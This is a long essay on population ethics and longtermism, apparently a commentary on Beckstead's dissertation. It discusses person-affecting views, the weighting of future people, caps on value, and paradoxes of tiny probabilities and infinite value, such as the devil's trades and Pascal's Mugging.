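In Voluntary Extinction, everyone agrees not to have children. Nobody minds, and everyone alive is a little better off as a result. A strict view implies that this is an improvement, but Beckstead, following Temkin, thinks it would be bad. Elliott Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* reports a starker case, in which future generations will exist only if one person endures the small pain of scratching a finger. Unless something other than welfare matters, many person-affecting views imply that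 the person should not scratch the finger, however many wonderful lives are at stake.

Strict asymmetric views seem to go further and favour extinction even when it benefits nobody. In Beckstead's example Mostly Good or Extinction, one future contains a huge number of people with excellent lives and a very few with a disease so painful that their lives are not worth living. The other future contains no people. If the miserable lives count against the first future but the excellent lives don't count in its favour, the empty future is better.

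The Risk-Averse Mother applies the same reasoning to one family. A mother can give her future child a 99.99% chance of a flourishing life and a 0.01% chance of a life not worth living, or she can make sure that the child has a neutral life. On a strict asymmetric view, the gamble has a possible cost and no possible benefit, so she should choose the neutral life. (If the same child will exist either way, only presentism counts that child as extra. To challenge necessitarianism and comparativism too, the case needs a different child in each outcome.)

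A defender could try to escape by judging the child's prospects instead of the outcomes. Creating someone with good prospects would be neutral, and creating someone with bad prospects would be bad. The mother may then take the gamble. Beckstead rejects this for two reasons. If the gamble fails, the view counts the result as bad, and if it succeeds, the view counts the result as neutral. An action that could turn out badly and could not turn out well must be bad in expectation, he argues, yet this view calls it neutral. Also, if a different child would exist in each outcome, no single child has good prospects, so the view does not apply. (On page 86 he says it would still be clear that the neutral life is better, but he must mean the gamble.)

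Later work has weakened these two objections. In a talk on *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (2019), Teruji Thomas distinguishes reasons that require us to do something from reasons that merely justify doing it. The prospect of good lives might justify creating a population that includes some bad lives, even if it could never require us to create anyone. Theron Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* builds a person-affecting view on a similar distinction.

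Thomas also shows how to extend such a theory to risky choices. In one version, when two options have the same expected number of people, we compare their expected total welfare, even if the options involve different people. Suppose a flourishing life is worth 100 and a bad one −100. The mother's gamble then has an expected welfare of 0.9999 × 100 − 0.0001 × 100 = 99.98, compared with 0 for the neutral life, whether or not each outcome has a different child. Beckstead's case is therefore a good objection to ignoring happy extra people altogether, but someone can accept the asymmetry without doing that.

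Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, makes a similar point about Mostly Good or Extinction. Consider three outcomes, where the numbers are lifetime welfare and a dash means that the person never exists:

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | – | – |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Under the asymmetry, A is not better than B, because B only adds lives worth living. C is plausibly better than B, since Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses. If A were better than C, A would also be better than B. So A is not better than C, even though C adds a life not worth living. Good lives can apparently cancel the badness of bad ones, even though adding good lives is not itself good.

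On an asymmetric view, new happy lives can cancel out good things too. Suppose we could raise Afryea's welfare from 5 to 6 and also add Beom-seok at 1. Giving them 5 each would be better, because it is more equal and has a higher total. But 5 each is not better than Afryea alone at 5, since the only difference is an additional good life. So the original change is not an improvement either, even though Afryea gains and adding Beom-seok is supposed to be neutral. If humanity's survival has some further value, such as continuing our culture, new happy lives might cancel that out as well. An asymmetric view can thus avoid recommending extinction in Beckstead's example, but Voluntary Extinction is a harder case for it, because it has trouble explaining why extinction would be worse than survival.

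### Giving extra people some weight

Moderate views can condemn Voluntary Extinction, because even a small weight on each possible person adds up over enough people. The difficulty is choosing the weight, and Parfit's Medical Programmes case suggests that it should be high. If a pregnant woman has Condition J, her child will have a handicap unless doctors treat her. Condition K causes the same handicap in any child a woman conceives while she has it, but it always disappears within two months, so she only has to wait before conceiving. There is only enough money to screen for one condition, and either programme would mean 1,000 fewer children with the handicap.

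Treating J helps particular children. A woman who waits for K to pass has a different child, as in Mogensen's case of the woman who waits a year to conceive. This is an example of the non-identity problem, in which a choice can lead to worse lives without making anyone worse off. Most people think the two programmes are equally good. But if extra people count for half as much as others, the programme for J is about twice as good as the one for K. Beckstead concludes that extra people must have a weight of at least 50%.

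The case Sight or Paid Pregnancy suggests a low weight for people who might never exist. A philanthropist can pay for operations to restore the sight of ten blind people, or pay couples to have ten children they would not otherwise have had. The operations seem better. But the ten children would gain sight and everything else in a good life, so the births look better if those children count equally. If restoring sight is worth a fifth as much as a whole good life, the operations are better only if extra people count for less than a fifth as much as existing people.

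A low weight causes trouble of its own. If it applies symmetrically, creating a child who will only suffer can be better than letting an existing person suffer from something milder. If it applies only to good lives, the Risk-Averse Mother returns in a less extreme form. Suppose the child has a 95% chance of a flourishing life worth 100 and a 5% chance of a bad life worth −100, and good extra lives count for 5%. The gamble is worth:

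0.95 × 100 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.75 − 5 = −0.25

So a 95% chance of a flourishing life ranks below a certainty of a neutral one. Beckstead's example only narrowly gives this result, since any weight above about 5.3% would reverse it. At a weight of 1%, though, the child would need a better than 99% chance of flourishing for that chance to rank higher.

The Medical Programmes is less of a problem for versions that Thornley calls "wide". These match up different people across outcomes, so that the child born after the two-month wait counts as a replacement for the child the woman would otherwise have had. On page 76, Beckstead lists Christopher Meacham's view, which is of this kind, among those he does not discuss. The same list includes unpublished work by Ralf Bader and views on which it is indeterminate whether creating happy people is good or neutral. Beckstead also leaves out Gregory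 Kavka's slave child case. He thinks most of his arguments carry over to the views he omits. The extinction cases do apply to wide views, because an empty future has nobody to match with the people in a full one, but his argument for a weight of at least 50% does not.

Even if people who might never exist counted for only 1% as much as others, Beckstead says, shaping the far future would still be very important. The 10 billion expected years would count as 100 million, which is a million times as long as the present century. A one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk would then be worth 100 years instead of 10,000, the same as doubling the value of this century. That would be an enormous achievement, so on Beckstead's main estimate, shaping the far future would still do more good than almost anything we could realistically do for the present. If humanity never settles other planetary systems,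 however, the same cut in risk would be worth only about five weeks. On an asymmetric view, only good lives would be discounted and bad lives would keep their full weight, so the future would have positive value only if there were more than 100 good lives for every equally bad one.

### The cost of equal weight

Sight or Paid Pregnancy is the only case Beckstead marks as a clear problem for Unrestricted Views. He accepts that people who hold these views may have to prefer paying for the births, at least if the births have no bad side effects. He finds this hard to believe, but not as hard as what person-affecting views imply about extinction. This doesn't mean that anyone must have children, because that would demand a great deal of people who don't want them, and giving to charity usually does more good.

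Thornley describes a larger sacrifice. Suppose that if everyone alive accepted a life barely worth living, the chance of a billion-year future full of wonderful lives would rise by less than one in a million. Total utilitarianism, combined with expected value, requires the sacrifice. Most person-affecting views do not, which is a large part of their attraction.

Thornley argues that the advantage is mostly an illusion. In his example, a surgeon splits Anna's brain and puts each half in a copy of her body. Without the operation, Anna's life has welfare 80. With it, she has welfare 70 before the split, and the two resulting people, who have all her memories and character, have welfare 100 each. If these two people are extra, many person-affecting views forbid the operation, even though it seems better for Anna. If they are not extra, the views face the old problems again. Enough barely good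 lives produced by splitting could outweigh the wonderful lives of the people who split, and people could have to make huge sacrifices for tiny chances of creating more such successors. The argument is ingenious, but it needs further assumptions, including that we add up welfare and must always do what is best. Thornley adds that dropping the duty to do what is best, as Beckstead advised in reply to Arrow, avoids the duty to make huge sacrifices without a person-affecting view.

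### Better futures and fewer bad lives

In a later essay for the Global Priorities Project, Beckstead offered a "relatively atheoretical" argument that avoids most of this dispute. It starts from Parfit's case of a community that uses up its resources, making life slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries after that. This is another non-identity case, because the choice changes who is born, yet almost everyone thinks the community should conserve its resources. Beckstead adds that improving life for N future people is N times as good as improving it for one, even if different people will exist as a result. So if the expected number of future people is enormous, lasting changes to their quality of life matter enormously. He says this is not an argument for preventing extinction, and he has no proof that importance keeps growing in proportion to the number of people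 when that number is vast.

Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, shows what it would cost to reject even this more modest conclusion. In the simplest example, 1 stands for a great life and 0 for one that is merely okay but still worth living:

| Outcome | Present person | Future person A | Future person B | Future person C | Future person D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great present, okay future | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
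| Okay present, great future | 0 | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Rearranged | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – |

The rearranged outcome has the same people as the great present. One of them is better off and none is worse off, so the rearranged outcome is better. It also has the same pattern of welfare as the great future, two great lives and one okay one, so those two outcomes are equally good if identities don't matter. The great future is therefore better than the great present, if "better than" is transitive.

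Person-affecting theorists will reject the assumption that identities don't matter, so Wilkinson gives another proof using the weaker assumption that we can always compare outcomes containing the same number of people. With further assumptions, the results extend to small chances of improving the future. They also cover improvements that enlarge the future population, as long as adding an excellent life to an improved outcome does not make it worse than the unimproved one. These results count strongly against the view that improving future lives can never take priority because it benefits nobody in particular. But they only compare futures that contain people, so they leave open whether an empty future would be worse than a full one.

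Another reason asymmetric views can give the far future great importance is that they count bad lives in full. In his talk *What does the future ask of us?* (2019), Mogensen uses Bostrom's estimate that 10^16 people could live on Earth over the next billion years. Infantile Tay-Sachs disease, which kills young children after great suffering, affects about one in 320,000 newborns in the United States. At that rate, about 31 billion future children would have it. Cutting the rate by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point would spare more children than there are people alive today.

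That seemingly tiny change would prevent about a quarter of all cases for a billion years. A one-in-a-million chance of eliminating the disease for good would spare about 31,000 children in expectation, or about 300 if humanity has only a 1% chance of lasting that long. That is a large benefit for one rare disease, but hardly an astronomical one. The case is much stronger if the future could contain far more suffering, for example among farmed animals, whom Mogensen also mentions. Thomas likewise concludes that a great many asymmetric views support reducing the number and severity of bad future lives. In Beckstead's terms, such reductions would be trajectory changes, so someone who sees no value in adding happy people could still accept the Main Thesis while giving much less priority to preventing extinction.

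## Limits on value, tiny probabilities and infinite outcomes

Even if every future person counts equally, another good century might add less value to a history that already contains a billion good centuries than to one that contains only a few. Period Independence rules this out, and in Chapter 5 of the dissertation Beckstead compares it with two rivals. On a Diminishing Value Model, each additional good period adds less than the last, but the total can still grow without limit, as the square root of a number does. On a Capped Model, the total approaches a ceiling that no number of good periods can exceed.

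Beckstead takes the idea of a ceiling on value from his supervisor, Larry Temkin. Gymnastics judges give at most ten points for each event, so there is a limit to how much a brilliant routine on the bars can make up for a fall from the beam. Temkin thinks ideals such as well-being may contribute to the value of an outcome in a similar way, though he rejects a ceiling on the value of further generations. A ceiling would weaken the case for shaping the far future, but it would also block one of the most awkward consequences of that case, that a tiny chance of enormous value can outweigh almost anything.

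### How low the ceiling would have to be

A ceiling defeats the Main Thesis only if a long future would reach it early. Suppose, for simplicity, that good years count in full up to the ceiling and for nothing beyond it. On Beckstead's probabilities (1% for a billion years, one in ten thousand for 100 trillion), a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk is then worth the following:

| Ceiling reached after | Worth of the cut |
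|---|---|
| 100 million years | 1 year |
| 1 billion years | 10 years |
| 1 trillion years | about 110 years |
| 100 trillion years or more | about 10,000 years |

Doubling the value of this century is worth 100 years, so the break-even ceiling is a little under a trillion years.

A ceiling also affects which far-future work is best. If the value of history will come close to the ceiling as long as humanity survives, making the future 1% better adds almost nothing, but preventing extinction can still raise that value from far below the ceiling to near it. Someone who believes in a fairly high ceiling should therefore agree with Bostrom's Maxipok more than Beckstead does.

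If each additional good period adds less value than the last, the result depends on how far and how soon that value falls. If it soon falls to a tenth and stays there, the cut is worth about 1,000 years, still ten times as much as doubling the value of this century. If it keeps falling towards zero, the argument can fail even without a ceiling on total value. For example, suppose the value of history is the square root of the number of good centuries, counting ours as the first. Doubling the value of this century is then about 3,000 times better than the cut. But if value has already fallen, perhaps because the universe is full of flourishing civilisations, present and future benefits shrink together and their ranking stays the same.

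### Ancient aliens and another 10^80 years

One pair of cases supports a limit on value. In The Last Colony, civilisation has lasted a billion years on a dying Earth and can settle one more planet for another billion. In The Very Last Colony, it has already lasted 100 trillion years when it gets the same chance. Settling the planet seems far more important in the first case, but Period Independence implies that it is equally important in both. Beckstead suspects that we are wrongly thinking in proportions, like the people who preferred saving 4,500 refugees in the smaller camp to saving the same number in the larger one.

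The Even Greater Future is a much harder case for a Capped Model. In this thought experiment, our descendants discover after 100 trillion years that physics allows them to flourish for another 10^80 years. Those extra years are worth almost nothing if our descendants have already reached the cap, and if they haven't, the cap is too high to affect any decision we are likely to face.

If a defender let the limit on value rise with whatever is possible, the value of a history would depend on the options people turned down. A civilisation that flourished for an extra billion years could count as worse than one that did not, merely because it had passed up 10^80 years.

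In the thought experiment Our Surprising History, world leaders have decided to build an asteroid defence system, mainly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that life on Earth was planted by a vast ancient people who had wonderful lives and are now in an inaccessible region of spacetime. If those lives have already brought the universe close to an upper limit on its value, the leaders should conclude that asteroid defence matters much less than they thought. Happy civilisations 10^1000 light years away would have the same effect, unless we treat distance in space differently from distance in time. Altruists might then have to study cosmology before deciding whether to protect the Earth. Diminishing Value Models have this problem too.

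The natural fix is to ignore whatever we cannot affect. If we do this when judging the value of outcomes, we get the absurd result that vast suffering beyond our reach would not make the world any worse. We could instead ignore distant events only when choosing what to do. Beckstead finds it strange that someone trying to do good would not choose the action with the best overall result, but he leaves the possibility open.

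Both models also lead to wrong conclusions about risk. Suppose later good periods count for only 5% of their original value while bad ones count in full. A gamble with a 90% chance of a period worth 100 and a 10% chance of one worth −100 then has an expected value of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5, which is worse than a guaranteed neutral period. (On page 122 Beckstead calls this a final rate of 95%, but by his own definition it is 5%.) Once value has reached the cap in a Capped Model, settling a new planet cannot add any, so even a slight chance of a miserable colony counts against settling it.

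Beckstead scores the models on nine test cases. Period Independence has trouble with two or three of them, and a cap on value that is reached early has trouble with eight. This tally is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the cases are variations on one story about a last colony, and by Beckstead's own account of moral intuition, such variations may add very little evidence. The asteroid case is stronger evidence, since it is hard to believe that people should check whether aliens existed long ago before protecting their descendants from an asteroid.

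### The devil's trades

In Chapter 6, Beckstead argues that every way of ranking gambles has a severe drawback. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) presents a revised version of the argument. In it, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers her ten years with probability 0.999 instead. She accepts, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999 × 0.999. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

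| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | about 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Every trade looks like a bargain, yet after 50,000 of them she will almost certainly die that night. (The dissertation has 10,000 trades at 0.9999 and puts the final chance at about one in 20,000. The correct figure is 37%, which is hardly a long shot. His number fits a probability of 0.999.)

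Any ranking of such gambles must have at least one of three features:

- *Timidity*: at some point, no finite increase in a payoff can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- *Recklessness*: for any guaranteed finite payoff and any probability above zero, however small, there is a finite payoff so large that this chance of getting it is better than the guarantee.
- *Non-transitivity*: A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

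If the woman is never timid, the devil can always make the next prize large enough for the trade to be an improvement. If "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is then better than the first. The devil can continue until the chance of winning is as small as he likes, so she is reckless.

Beckstead's own premises are reckless because they imply that a chance p of n good periods, each worth v, is worth p × n × v. However small p is, this exceeds any fixed amount if n is large enough. A Capped Model combined with expected value is timid, because a chance p of a prize can never be worth more than p times the cap.

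### The price of refusing long shots

Timidity has strange effects even when the probabilities are ordinary. Suppose 10^10 years of happy life would bring someone very close to the upper limit on value, and they must choose between two coin tosses. The first gives them 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives them 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. On a timid view, they should choose the first, because the extra second of misery matters more than all the extra happy years. If badness has a limit too, the results are worse. We might have to let 10^80 people suffer for a year on heads, rather than 10 trillion, so that one person gets two enjoyable days on tails instead of one.

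Beckstead and Thomas also argue against timidity without assuming an upper limit. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of being switched on, in which case it saves 1,000 lives. An engineer changes it so that, when switched on, it usually saves 10,000 lives but 1% of the time saves only 999. That looks like a clear improvement. Each further change multiplies the usual number by ten and removes one life from the failure case. After 1,000 changes in all, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person who prefers the original 10% chance of saving 1,000 must reject one of these improvements or give up transitivity.

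Some philosophers, including Bradley Monton, would ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. But a 50% chance of ten happy years consists of chances of countless slightly different lives, each of which may be extremely improbable, and ignoring them all would make the ten years worthless. Beckstead and Thomas suggest ignoring the extreme ends of the range of outcomes instead, except to break ties. A small change in probability around the threshold would still make an oddly large difference. If the threshold were 1 in 100,000, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize would be better than any guaranteed good. Yet a probability just below the threshold of creating 10^80 lives would be no better than a probability just above it of creating one life.

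### Accepting them

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, accepts roughly what Beckstead calls recklessness. Wilkinson calls this claim about finite values "fanaticism", as does Jeffrey Russell, who criticizes the arguments for it. The dissertation uses the word only for a claim about infinitely good outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas call a closely related claim "infinity obsession" to avoid confusion.

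Wilkinson argues that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study, for example, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. Monton objects that we live only once, so we may never make enough bets for a long shot to pay off. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on countless people's choices, and some of their long shots will eventually pay off. This reply works for independent bets, but if everyone bets on humanity reaching the stars and that turns out to be impossible, they all lose.

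The argument Wilkinson considers strongest is about the ancient Indus Valley, whose history we know little about and cannot change. Suppose someone thinks a particular long shot is no better than a safe option. If they are uncertain in the right way about how much value there was in the Indus Valley, adding that unknown amount to both options can make the long shot better, because it then has at least as good a chance of reaching any given total value, and a better chance for some totals. Yet if historians discovered the true amount, whatever it was, the person would again think the long shot no better. It seems irrational to choose now what one knows one would not favour after learning more.

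*On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) shows that this reasoning can also be used against reckless views. These views allow gambles like the St Petersburg game, which gives a 1/2 chance of 2 happy lives, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. On a reckless view, a game of this kind can be better than every result it could have. Suppose there are two such games, independent of each other, and one has slightly better prizes. That game is better before either is played. But whatever its result, it will yield only a finite number of lives, so once the result is known, the other game, still unplayed, is better. A reckless person who chooses the game with better prizes therefore knows in advance that they would favour the other one after learning the result.

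Russell also challenges the principle that events we cannot affect never change which option is better. The St Petersburg game, W, gives 2, 4, 8 and so on happy lives. Games X and Y each give 1, 3, 7 and so on, always one life fewer than W, with the same probabilities. W is better than either, so the principle implies that W here and the same W in a distant galaxy are better than X here and Y there. But an extra coin flip can link the games. On heads, X gives one life and Y gives one fewer than twice W's number, and on tails they swap. X and Y each keep their original probabilities, but together they always produce exactly as many lives as the two copies of W. If only the number of happy lives matters, the principle is therefore false.

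Russell does not claim to know whether fanaticism in the finite sense is true. The result also slightly weakens Beckstead's case against caps, because Our Surprising History relies on the same feeling that distant lives cannot matter to our choices. A principle restricted to gambles with finitely many outcomes could still support his case, but it would need a justification that doesn't also support the general principle.

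### When the prize is infinite

Recklessness leads to fanaticism in the dissertation's sense if infinitely good outcomes are possible. Given any guaranteed finite number of happy years and any probability p above zero, a reckless person prefers a chance p of some much larger finite number. Living happily for ever is better still, so they must also prefer a chance p of that to the guaranteed years. This holds for every p, so they must prefer any chance of an infinite benefit, however small, to any finite benefit. The same argument applies to the flourishing of civilisation, so Beckstead's premises also lead to fanaticism if infinitely good outcomes are possible.

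Beckstead rejects two simple ways of handling infinite outcomes. The first is to give them a probability of exactly zero, which would mean accepting a bet that wins you a penny if they are impossible and loses your life savings if they aren't. The second is to treat all chances of an infinite reward as equally good, but being certain of heaven is clearly better than having a one-in-a-million chance of it.

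Being fairly confident that value has an upper limit may not prevent recklessness either. Suppose a person gives some credence to several moral theories, and both the person and the theories rank gambles by expected utility. Suppose the person also prefers any option that is better on one theory and worse on none. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the person's overall utility is a weighted sum of the theories' utilities, with every weight positive. If one theory's utility has no upper limit, the sum normally has none, so a little credence in a reckless theory makes the person reckless. This is also a reason to doubt that we should handle moral uncertainty in that way.

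A more hopeful reply is that fanaticism may not change what we should do. Someone in 1500 who wanted people to have telephones would have done better to support education and science than to draw designs for one. Similarly, if infinite value is possible, our descendants are more likely than we are to find out how to create it, so protecting their future may be the best policy whether or not we accept fanaticism. But fanaticism would support this policy for a strange reason, and could later recommend a different one. A civilisation almost certain that infinite value was impossible might still spend nearly everything on searching for it, when it could have built a utopia.

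If the universe already contains infinitely many good lives, then on some ways of comparing infinities, nothing we do can add to the total value. A Capped Model that counts those distant lives has a similar result, because the universe's value has already reached the cap.

### Using inconsistent principles

Beckstead leaves the paradox unsolved. In Chapter 7, he recommends using his original premises to compare finite outcomes and assuming that whatever is best for the far future is also best for achieving infinite value. If that assumption fails and we have to weigh infinite outcomes against finite ones, he says we should switch to a timid approach. He admits that this makes our rankings non-transitive and expects that more rational versions of us would do something else.

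Beckstead defends his approach by arguing that people can reason well from inconsistent assumptions if they do it "tastefully" and have no better alternative. Physicists used Niels Bohr's model of the atom for more than a decade although they knew it was inconsistent, and mathematicians kept using set theory while they looked for a way to repair Cantor's version. Moral theories, like software, are most likely to fail on extreme inputs that nobody designed them for, so Beckstead would rather not apply one theory to every case.

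One weakness of the comparison is that physicists could test Bohr's model against experiments to learn where it worked, but we have no independent check on where a theory of value works. A person with good taste may just be using whichever premise gives the answer they already wanted.

Beckstead's rule also separates finite prizes from infinite ones, although the worry is about far-fetched prizes. The devil's last ticket offers a finite number of years, so the rule still recommends it over the first. He says he is not deeply disturbed by finite recklessness, but the rule does not help anyone who is. It also does not exclude Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger promises an enormous but finite reward in return for your wallet.

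Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, offer a "many muggers" reply, modelled on the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager. For every far-fetched reward for paying the mugger, there may be an equally far-fetched reward for refusing. This suggests that a long shot is better judged by whether we have evidence that it is more likely to help than to harm. Asteroid tracking passes this test, since we know how asteroids kill and how a warning could help. Chappell's defence of the time of perils against Thorstad relied on a similar comparison. But if the far-fetched rewards don't cancel exactly, a large enough prize can still make the remaining difference decisive.

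Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, points out that it is hard to find a view that undermines the case for mainstream work on the far future without also undermining the case for seatbelts, voting or safer nuclear reactors. But he calls it naive to insist on preventing extinction even when the chance of success is one in a quadrillion.

On Beckstead's figures, a one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk has a one in 10 billion chance of making the difference between extinction and a 100-trillion-year future. If we ignored outcomes with a probability below one in a billion, we would still count this benefit, because the long future has a probability of about one in ten thousand whether or not anyone reduces the risk. If we instead ignored any difference we had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of making, we would count only the chance of saving a billion-year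 future, and doubling the value of the century would again be the better choice. But a hundred such reductions together would pass the same threshold, so the answer would depend on whether we judged them one at a time or as a single programme.
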